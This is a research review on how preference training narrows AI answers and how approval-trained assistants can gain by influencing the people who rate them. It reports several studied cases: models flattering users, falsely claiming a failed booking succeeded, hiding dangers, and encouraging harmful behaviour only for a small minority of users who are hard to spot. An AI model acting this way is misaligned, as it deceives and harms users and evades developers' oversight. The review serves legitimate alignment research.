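Some of the variety in a base model's answers is useless. It may answer a question with a fragment of code or wander off the subject. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training mostly removes such answers and merges the useful ones into a single longer reply. In their title, "distributional" pluralism means expressing different views in different answers, and "Overton" pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views in one answer.

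One study compared Llama 2 7B before and after post-training, using 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial subjects. GPT-4 classified five answers to each question from each model as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the trained model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent across its answers to the same question. Its answers were also about eleven times as long.

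They checked whether the trained model's answers left out anything useful on 50 other open-ended questions, such as how to manage one's time better. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content appeared in the trained model's answer. The base-model answers whose content appeared least tended to be unhelpful.

This is good evidence that models can lose less information than the fall in variety between their answers suggests. It is compatible with the penalised optimum, because the single winning answer may be a compromise. In the Borda examples, an answer that few people rank last can outscore the majority's favourite. With a small β, the model would then almost always give the compromise, which would still include the minority's view.

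However, GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and it had also been through post-training. If it favours the same kinds of answers as the trained model, it may mark down exactly the views that training removes. "Both" also covers an answer that gives one side four paragraphs and the other a sentence. Merging works only when an answer can include more than one view. A story has one plot, and someone who asks which of two job offers to accept may want a recommendation.

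Karouzos and colleagues tested the argument that models lose variety because they give fewer wrong answers. They used tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among the correct ones only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in variety remained after they removed the wrong answers. The share was 57 to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. Quality control therefore explains most of the loss in programming but little of it in instruction following. Researchers can't repeat the calculation for a contested moral question because they have no list of correct answers.

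The Olmo figures are also consistent with merging. The Instruct model's answers to the PRISM questions contradicted one another less than the base model's did, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of stance. But the answers would also contradict one another less if each one presented both sides. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to count the views in each answer and measure how much space each view gets.

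Lake and colleagues also found that a base model, given examples and hints about content, could produce answers as close to the trained model's as the trained model's were to one another. This suggests that post-training selects from what the base model could already write. Zhang, Milli and colleagues got much more varied replies by asking a single model for diverse values, so ordinary trained models can still produce much of the variety on request. But Dierking and colleagues have shown that training can remove it, and a user who doesn't know that another view exists is unlikely to ask for it.

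### Changing the penalty

Since the penalty causes part of the problem, several proposals replace it. Xiao and colleagues derive a substitute, preference matching, that rewards the assistant for spreading its probability over many answers:

average score + entropy

Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is highest when all answers are equally likely. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r), so if raters split 60–40 between two answers, the model produces them in the same 60–40 proportion, whichever one the reference model preferred.

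In practice the reference model also keeps the text readable. Without it, OPT-1.3B produced near-gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of about 2,300 instead of about 7. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new rule only to answers that the reference model found reasonably probable and kept the old penalty for the rest. They then measured how much the assistant's preferences between pairs of answers differed from the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. At a β of 1, the difference fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

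The match was still far from perfect, and the Llama model's answers became more than twice as long and their perplexity rose somewhat. The method also uses the reward model as its target, so it would reproduce any mistakes in the scores.

Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives developers a dial between the two extremes. The usual penalty does two jobs, encouraging spread and keeping the text close to what the reference model would write, and β sets the strength of both. Slocum and colleagues give the encouragement to spread its own weight, α. The assistant's odds become

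(reference odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

With the 60–40 raters, an 80–20 reference model and a β of 0.1, standard training, where α is also 0.1, gives A 99.6% of the time. Doubling α to 0.2 reduces this to 94%, and an α of 1 gives 63%, close to the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate settings worked best because quality declined at high values of α. Those settings will still amplify the majority, though less than standard training does.

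They tested soft preference learning on Mistral-7B against DPO. The usual way to get more varied text from a trained model is to raise its temperature, which makes each next word more random and soon produces nonsense. In all nine comparisons, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the temperature. In six, it also beat more careful ways of sampling words.

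In mathematics, varied answers help someone who can check many attempts, but someone who asks once is better off with the model's best guess. On hard school problems, with 128 attempts at each, a mild version of the method solved 58% and standard DPO solved 49%. On easy problems with a single attempt, the same version solved 24% and DPO solved 34%. The gain on hard problems wasn't secure, because DPO with a better sampling method did better on one of the two sets.

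Neither method lets a developer decide that a particular subject needs balance. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer specifies how often each view should appear and training penalises departures from that mix. They prove that the optimum changes only how often each view appears and keeps RLHF's relative probabilities for answers within a view. Suppose RLHF alone would produce view A 98% of the time and the target is 60%. If the new penalty has the same weight as RLHF's existing penalty, the optimal model produces view A about 90% of the time.

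In a preliminary test with two settings, a Llama model moved toward the rewarded side of one cultural contrast, and its answers on another came closer to the target mix. Another AI model judged which view each answer expressed. To save computation, the researchers pooled these judgements across prompts, so a model could satisfy the target by always favouring individualism at work and collectivism at home. They argue that the overall mix is what matters in use. Someone also has to choose the target, and a survey majority, an equal split and a panel of experts would each give a different one.

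### Changing the score

Other remedies keep more information about what different raters wanted. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. It can distinguish an answer that everybody finds acceptable from one that half the raters love and half hate, even if both have the same average. This helps a developer find contested answers but not decide what to do with them. Optimising the average narrows the output as before, and avoiding answers with a wide range of scores will probably make the assistant blander. The model also doesn't identify which users would love a contested answer and which would hate it.

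Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proved that a single reward cannot be best for groups with different preferences, and they propose optimising for whichever group does worst. In the 60–40 example, if each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, and we ignore the penalty, the worst-off group does best when the assistant gives A and B equally often. The split would be the same if the minority were 1% of users. This protects small groups, but it means that most people get the answer they don't want half the time.

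The outcome also depends on how much each group cares relative to the others. If the minority valued B at 10 instead of 1, the rule would give B only 9% of the time, because fewer B answers would be enough to stop that group from being the worst off. Votes don't reveal these values, so a developer has to assume a common scale.

Personalisation avoids the need for one answer that suits everybody. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to turn a few of a person's comparisons into a short numerical description of their tastes. The reward model then scores each answer using the text and this description. The method needs several comparisons known to come from the same person, but no information about their age, politics or nationality. Because comparisons don't fix the scale of a person's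 scores, the researchers add a step that keeps different users' scores within the same range.

They report that their reward models outperformed existing methods by 10 to 25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences. This measures how well the models predict choices. Finding out whether people are happier with an assistant trained on the scores would require a separate test. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% from personalised models on LaMP, a set of personalised language tasks, and argues that people with minority preferences can get better service without making it worse for the majority.

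This assumes that the system infers each person's preferences correctly. People who answer the same question inconsistently will sometimes leave a small set of comparisons that misrepresents their preferences, and a low β would amplify even a slight error. Gârbacea recognises that stable preferences are hard to separate from passing noise and suggests that systems keep learning from ratings, corrections and how people use the answers. Developers can also personalise without new training by putting a user's preferences into the prompt. That approach depends on the model's ability to adopt a view on request, which one-sided training damaged in Dierking and colleagues' experiment.

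Personalisation also shifts the narrowing from the population to the individual. If the assistant read the 100 raters perfectly and β were low, it would give A to 60 people and B to 40. Its output across the population would match their preferences exactly, but each person would almost never see the other answer. Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles, entrenched values and manipulation are real risks, and proposes limiting personalisation with safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules can block dangerous answers but may not block those that only repeat what a user already thinks.

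## Why a system trained on approval can gain by changing the people who approve

An assistant trained on approval can raise its score by giving people answers they already want. It could also do so by changing what people approve of. The formula for the optimised assistant leaves out this second possibility, because it holds the raters' scores fixed while training changes the assistant.

### A model in which the person's judgement can move

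*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes the person in the problem that the system solves. Reinforcement learning normally describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that gives each step a value. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, and gives each θ its own reward function. An action earns reward now, but it may also change θ, which changes the value of everything the system does afterwards.

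θ includes anything that affects how someone evaluates the system, such as beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Flattery that puts a rater in a generous mood for five minutes changes θ, and so does a lasting political conversion. Influence in this model is therefore a wider category than preference change in the strict sense, which has to last.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how θ develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises it makes θ develop differently. This definition covers side effects, so the incentive can exist even if the system does not plan to change anyone.

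In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Seeing them turns Bob into a believer, and he remains one for as long as the system keeps showing them. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. How much Bob values each action depends on which state he is in.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
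| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system values each step by Bob's view at that moment. Over H steps, the two consistent policies earn

always show = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

always do nothing = 10 × H

Over two steps, showing Bob the theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he objects at the start.

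A stronger objection from Bob would only postpone this. If the first exposure lowered his reward by 10,000 instead of 100, converting him would produce a net gain from the 113th step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the results of actions are certain and nobody can reverse the influence. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

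Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding from this result that Bob is better off as a believer assumes the two Bobs use the same scale, so that 100 points from one can make up for 100 points from the other. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by making his objection larger the further ahead the system plans, but Bob the believer could then raise his own numbers, and the two could go on doing this forever.

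### Holding the person to their first judgement

A developer could instead judge every step by the preferences the person had at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, showing him conspiracy theories always counts as a loss of 100, so the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer when the developer learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him a believer. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system converts him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, which here applies to one person rather than a society. Retraining might not help, because a believer would ask to remain one.

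Scoring a system by a person's initial view can lead it to change that person. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike a poet's life. A system that uses his initial view encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him writing, even though he later values each step at −10.

Bob's case seems easy because most people trust his natural state more. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the same numbers in a case about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from influence would nudge Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the numbers can treat them differently.

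### Planning less far ahead

One simple precaution is to make the system plan only one or two steps ahead. It would then leave Bob alone, because the gain from converting him comes too late. A short horizon also prevents any influence that takes many steps, since the system can't discover a ten-step strategy when it trains on only two steps.

But some influence pays off immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait earns more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead recommends clickbait, while one with a longer horizon also counts the loss of trust and mostly avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But making users addicted takes time, so a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to do that. Changing the horizon may therefore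 remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

A rater usually scores an answer after reading it, by which time the answer may have affected the rater. If Bob evaluates a single exposure after it has converted him, he gives it 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, so the system can gain from influencing him within one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF for chatbots can resemble this case, and that this may explain why models learn to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

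### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose view should count.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's view at each moment | Converts Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| Final reward | By the person's view at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | By the person's view at the start | Can lock in a view, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
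| Natural-shifts reward | By the views the person would have held without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their views beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the current view, with a ban on changing how views develop | Often leaves the system with little it may do |
| Myopic reward | By the current view, one step at a time | Serves clickbait and makes the system less capable |
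| Privileged reward | By one view that the developer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that view, and can still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Accepts a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing, as in Bob's case |

Banning all influence would be a poor answer, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly to change. Carroll and colleagues propose a criterion called unambiguous desirability, which allows only changes that every version of the person accepts. If several policies pass, the system has to choose one that can't be improved on for one version without making things worse for another. But natural Bob and Bob the believer disagree about everything, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

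These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows every reward function and how it changes. Real developers know much less. The failures are more troubling because they occur even under this assumption: a developer with nothing left to learn about a person must still choose which of that person's views to use. The analysis shows that each objective fails in at least one case, not that every system will manipulate its users. How often such cases arise depends on whether real people reward being influenced.

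### Language models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would find such strategies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

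The experiments used four settings. In the first, the model wrote a single reply to someone tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. In the second, it wrote a single reply to someone with a political opinion and learned to agree with even extreme opinions. In the third, the model tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the fourth, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the dangers so that more of them would try it.

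These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, but they don't all involve changing the person. Users who wanted encouragement to take drugs already approved of it, so the model only had to learn what they liked. The false booking changed what the user believed. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the model's reply influenced what users did, and their experience then affected their later ratings. However, the researchers had programmed the simulated users to have a good experience after the harmful choice, a setup they describe as unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to influence users when doing so raises its ratings, but not that influencing real people would raise them.

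Williams and colleagues argue that a model can learn manipulation even if it wins approval from only a few users. In a therapy setting, they had most simulated users reward good advice and a small minority reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Those descriptions implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could miss the problem, because the model treated almost everyone well.

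Common safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to discard conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

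Williams and colleagues also trained several of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and found that harmful behaviour increased in those too. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small Llama model, but all the users were still simulated. For evidence from people, the team cites a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators misjudged which answers were correct, so the study supports the claim about deception more than the claim about changed preferences.

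### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

A milder version of this occurred in a commercial assistant in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it acknowledged that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

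The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user ratings can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included several other changes, among them better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

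The tests before release depended partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The model also did well on prepared questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

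Users who already enjoy agreement will reward it, and a model trained on their ratings will agree more, so the episode can be explained without supposing that the model changed anyone's preferences. The episode is strong evidence that approval can be a misleading measure of an assistant's quality. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the separate effect of each.

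The company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later, as with clickbait. It would help less in a case like Bob's, because a person who has come to like the influence will also report long-term satisfaction.

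### How users rated conversations that could distort their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for influence in 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai. The site is Anthropic's consumer service, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. AI models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read them. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifications were within one step of a human's on a four-step severity scale.

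The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality if the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot, and to distort the user's value judgements if the user systematically hands moral decisions to the assistant.

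Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Distorting reality usually meant validating what the user already believed rather than inventing something new.

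Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages the assistant had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it and expressed no regret.

The study found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, the category closest to a change of preference. The method was very unlikely to find one, because it depended on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may see nothing to regret. This result is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

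The ratings came from a separate set of conversations, on which users had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Training on these ratings without correction would tend to reward the assistant for such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) built around Anthropic's usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

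The link between potential harm and approval could have several causes. People choose which conversations to rate, and those who seek personal advice may give a thumbs-up more readily than programmers do. Sharma and colleagues note that people may also have a robust wish to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings reflect a real preference. They also found that moderate and severe potential for harm became more common in the feedback data over the year, especially after May 2025. They can't say why, since the people who send feedback may have changed along with the models.

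### How much influence a single reply can reward

Most preference training for chatbots scores each reply on its own, so the assistant gains nothing in training if a user becomes easier to please next month. The scorer is also often a paid rater who will never use the finished assistant. These are good reasons to doubt that today's preference training teaches an assistant to reshape anyone's tastes over months.

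Williams and colleagues tested whether longer planning increases harmful behaviour by training over up to ten steps, but found no significant increase compared with training over one or two. They blame unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the result is equally consistent with longer planning adding little in these settings.

A single reply can influence its rating without having a lasting effect on the rater. The assistant that encouraged drug use and the one that agreed with extreme politics each wrote only one reply before being rated. A confident tone can also make a wrong answer seem right long enough for the rater to approve it.

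Paid raters are harder to exploit than users. An assistant normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. A user's messages, and any memory the product keeps of earlier conversations, reveal far more about what will please that user. There is therefore more reason for concern when developers train on users' own ratings, and more still if they reward satisfaction over weeks or months.

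An assistant can also change people without gaining anything from it. If training makes a model give one answer almost every time, its users may move toward that answer even though no reward depended on the change. Only trials with people can establish whether this happens.

### Whose judgement should count when it moves

If raters' approval can change, a developer has to decide which approval to train on. The choice depends on why raters' judgements should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that developers often mix them without noticing.

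Under extension, raters stand in for the designers and judge each answer as the designers would if they had time. The designers can overrule any rating they disagree with and test raters against answers they have labelled themselves. If a rater's taste drifts, the designers treat it as an error to correct. But the designers read the assistant's answers too, and their own judgement may drift with no one to correct it.

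Raters who serve as evidence help the developer find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would consider it offensive. On questions of truth, a change in the raters is welcome if it makes them more accurate. Raters become better judges if they learn to notice invented references, for example, and worse if they learn to trust a confident tone. On questions about public opinion, the ratings should change when the public changes its mind. If only the raters' views shift, they no longer represent the public.

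Raters with authority have the right to decide, whether or not there is a correct answer. Coyne compares a group of such raters to a small legislature. He argues that a lone annotator lacks this authority, and that a group can acquire it only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. A legislature may change its mind, so a change alone doesn't make the group's new judgement less valid. But if the assistant caused the change by flattering or misleading the group, the developer would be bound by a decision that its own product had influenced.

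Raters in different roles should also be asked different questions. Raters who extend the designers' judgment can be asked which answer best fits company policy, while raters who provide evidence about other people can be asked whether most people would find an answer offensive. A rater with authority might be asked directly whether the system should be able to produce the answer. Agreement among raters is a sensible check when they extend the designers' judgment or answer questions of fact, but not when they represent a divided public.

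By these standards, a thumbs-up has little authority. Users choose whether to press the button, and nobody has asked them to decide how the assistant should treat everyone else. Their ratings are better understood as evidence that someone liked a reply, which helps in judging tone but is much less useful for judging whether a persecution story is true. Coyne recommends that developers divide annotation into separate questions and choose the role annotators should play in each. A company could then ask specialists about medical accuracy and a representative panel about how blunt the assistant should be, without combining their ratings into one general preference.

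The three roles don't settle Bob's case. If raters are evidence about what is true, Bob is a bad source on conspiracies once he believes in them. If the question is what Bob wants to read, his preferences before and after his conversion count equally, and choosing between them requires judging which kinds of influence are legitimate.

Some critics would therefore rely less on preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function for a system to discover, and they concede that reward functions may not be the best way to express norms, or values based on what people could agree to. They cite *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) on both points. A norm can stay the same while approval changes. For example, OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy throughout the GPT-4o episode, even while users' ratings favoured it.

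Someone still has to write the norms, and a fixed set can hold people to an old judgement just as initial reward does. Sharma and colleagues object to training assistants on predetermined "good" values because they believe people have to discover their values for themselves. An assistant that replaces a user's judgement with its own may disempower that person even if it means well. A rule against claiming that a failed booking succeeded mostly avoids this problem because it protects users whatever they value, but a rule about whether to nudge Diana off her couch has to favour one of her two judgements over the other.

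## How using trained models changes what users say they like and value

Since 2023, several research teams have given people assistants that behave in different ways and compared what they said afterwards. The trials cover preferences about AI behaviour, opinions on public issues and moral judgements. In nearly all of them, the researchers made the assistant lean further in one direction than it otherwise would. Such trials can show that a behaviour affects users, but not that preference training produces enough of it to have the same effect.

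### Four weeks with warm and cold assistants

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest and longest of these trials. The trial studied users' taste for relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model jokes, claims to have feelings and life experiences, and presents itself as invested in the user.

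They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it wrote. They trained the vector on pairs of warm and cold replies, using a variant of direct preference optimisation. A multiplier, λ, sets how strongly the vector is applied and in which direction. At a λ of 1, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 became very friendly, at −1 it became cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it. In simulated conversations where the user asked for the opposite style, the steered model hardly changed, while models that had only a written instruction about style largely abandoned it.

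In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of five versions (λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. Random assignment determined which version they used, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model had notes on their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

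The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. Every scale runs from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, no detectable difference | Steady |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
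| Sees the assistant as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Steady from the first week |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Adjusted for answers before the trial |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | Asked at the end |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Asked at the end |

The gap in engagement closed because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people coming to like the cold versions more. Dropout did not differ between versions, so dissatisfied users leaving doesn't explain the pattern. Averaged over the month, people liked a moderately warm version (λ of 0.5) better than either the warmest version or the cold ones.

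Kirk and colleagues interpret the decline as habituation, a pleasure fading with repetition. Ratings of helpfulness didn't change, as they probably would have if people had instead been learning what each assistant was good for. Each person rated only the version they had, so the ratings don't show whether a month with a warm assistant would change someone's choice between a warm and a cold reply, which is the kind of judgement a preference dataset records.

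### What a first impression leaves out

Developers usually collect preferences after a single interaction, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings systematically overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Warmth's advantage in the first session was well over twice its advantage in the twentieth, and strongly optimising a model on first-session ratings would amplify that overestimate. Ratings from the last session still favoured warmth, so collecting preferences later would weaken the push toward it but not reverse it.

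Participants grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. The researchers describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may be partly a reaction to the ending. Kirk and colleagues also fitted a trend to each person's ratings and found that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. But their main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a slight change counts as much as a steep one.

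The trial's best evidence that people came to want something different is their answer about future companionship. The researchers asked about AI in general, rather than one assistant, before and after the four weeks. A single session with a warm version made no detectable difference a month later. Beliefs about whether AI is really conscious also shifted after four weeks of use but not after one session, although most people still thought AI was not conscious. Both answers came on the last day of use, so neither meets the strict definition of preference change until someone asks the same people again after they have stopped.

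The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (mainly wellbeing, depression and anxiety) or social health (loneliness and social connection). They slightly improved participants' mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Giving the model notes on earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did, but the average rate did not differ between the warm and cold versions.

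*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* also found no change in attitudes. Its 52 participants had friend-like conversations with a chatbot and also spent time writing a journal. Their general attitude to chatbots averaged 3.37 after the conversations and 3.40 after the journal writing. This doesn't contradict the larger trial, because someone can start to see an assistant as a friend without holding a better opinion of chatbots. But it suggests that friendly conversation doesn't change some attitudes.

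### Why people approve of advice that takes their side

The steering vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. On standard tests, the model's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so people who preferred the warm versions may partly have liked being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested agreement directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

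They first tested eleven models as released, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. This figure alone is weak evidence of flattery, because a model answering at random would side with the writer 50% of the time. The comparison on ordinary requests for advice is better evidence, because the human advisers there could approve or disapprove.

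In the first experiment on users, 804 people each read one of four such disputes and imagined that they were the writer. Half then read GPT-4o's reply, which took the writer's side, and half read a rewritten reply that agreed with the community. The model was the November 2024 version, which predates the flattering update that OpenAI later withdrew. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right and about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

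Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. This time the researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. The differences were smaller but in the same direction. People whose actions the model treated as reasonable were about one point surer that they had been right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

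In both experiments, people rated the agreeable model's replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it 6 to 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They called it objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical model that way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In that version too, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

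The live experiment, however, compared the agreeable model with one instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and included no balanced adviser. Some of the gap in certainty may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. People may also have wanted to return to the agreeable model because the critical one condemned them. The experiment with written disputes made a fairer comparison, because its critical reply followed arguments that human readers had made, but its participants were judging somebody else's dispute.

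The changes in judgement were also narrow. Someone who feels surer that they were right in an argument with their sister has changed their view of one event, but may have the same general view of when people should apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether they went on to apologise.

The favourable ratings also don't show that flattery creates a taste for flattery, since people probably liked agreement before they took part. The closest evidence on whether this liking grows is from the four-week trial, where the warm and more sycophantic versions became less engaging with use. That counts against a simple loop in which people enjoy agreement more the longer they receive it, though a growing wish for company could still bring them back.

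Influence within a single conversation is enough to create a problem for a developer who trains on users' approval. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system can gain by influencing a person before that person rates it. Cheng and colleagues found that replies that made people more certain they were right also got better ratings. The influence may not have caused the better ratings, because people could have liked being supported whether or not it convinced them. But training on those ratings would reward the influence either way.

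### Opinions that move while people write

Research on opinions has concentrated on writing assistants, which influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without assistance. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested continuations whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

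People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. An assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting its suggestions. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still moved toward the assistant's view, though less than those who rushed.

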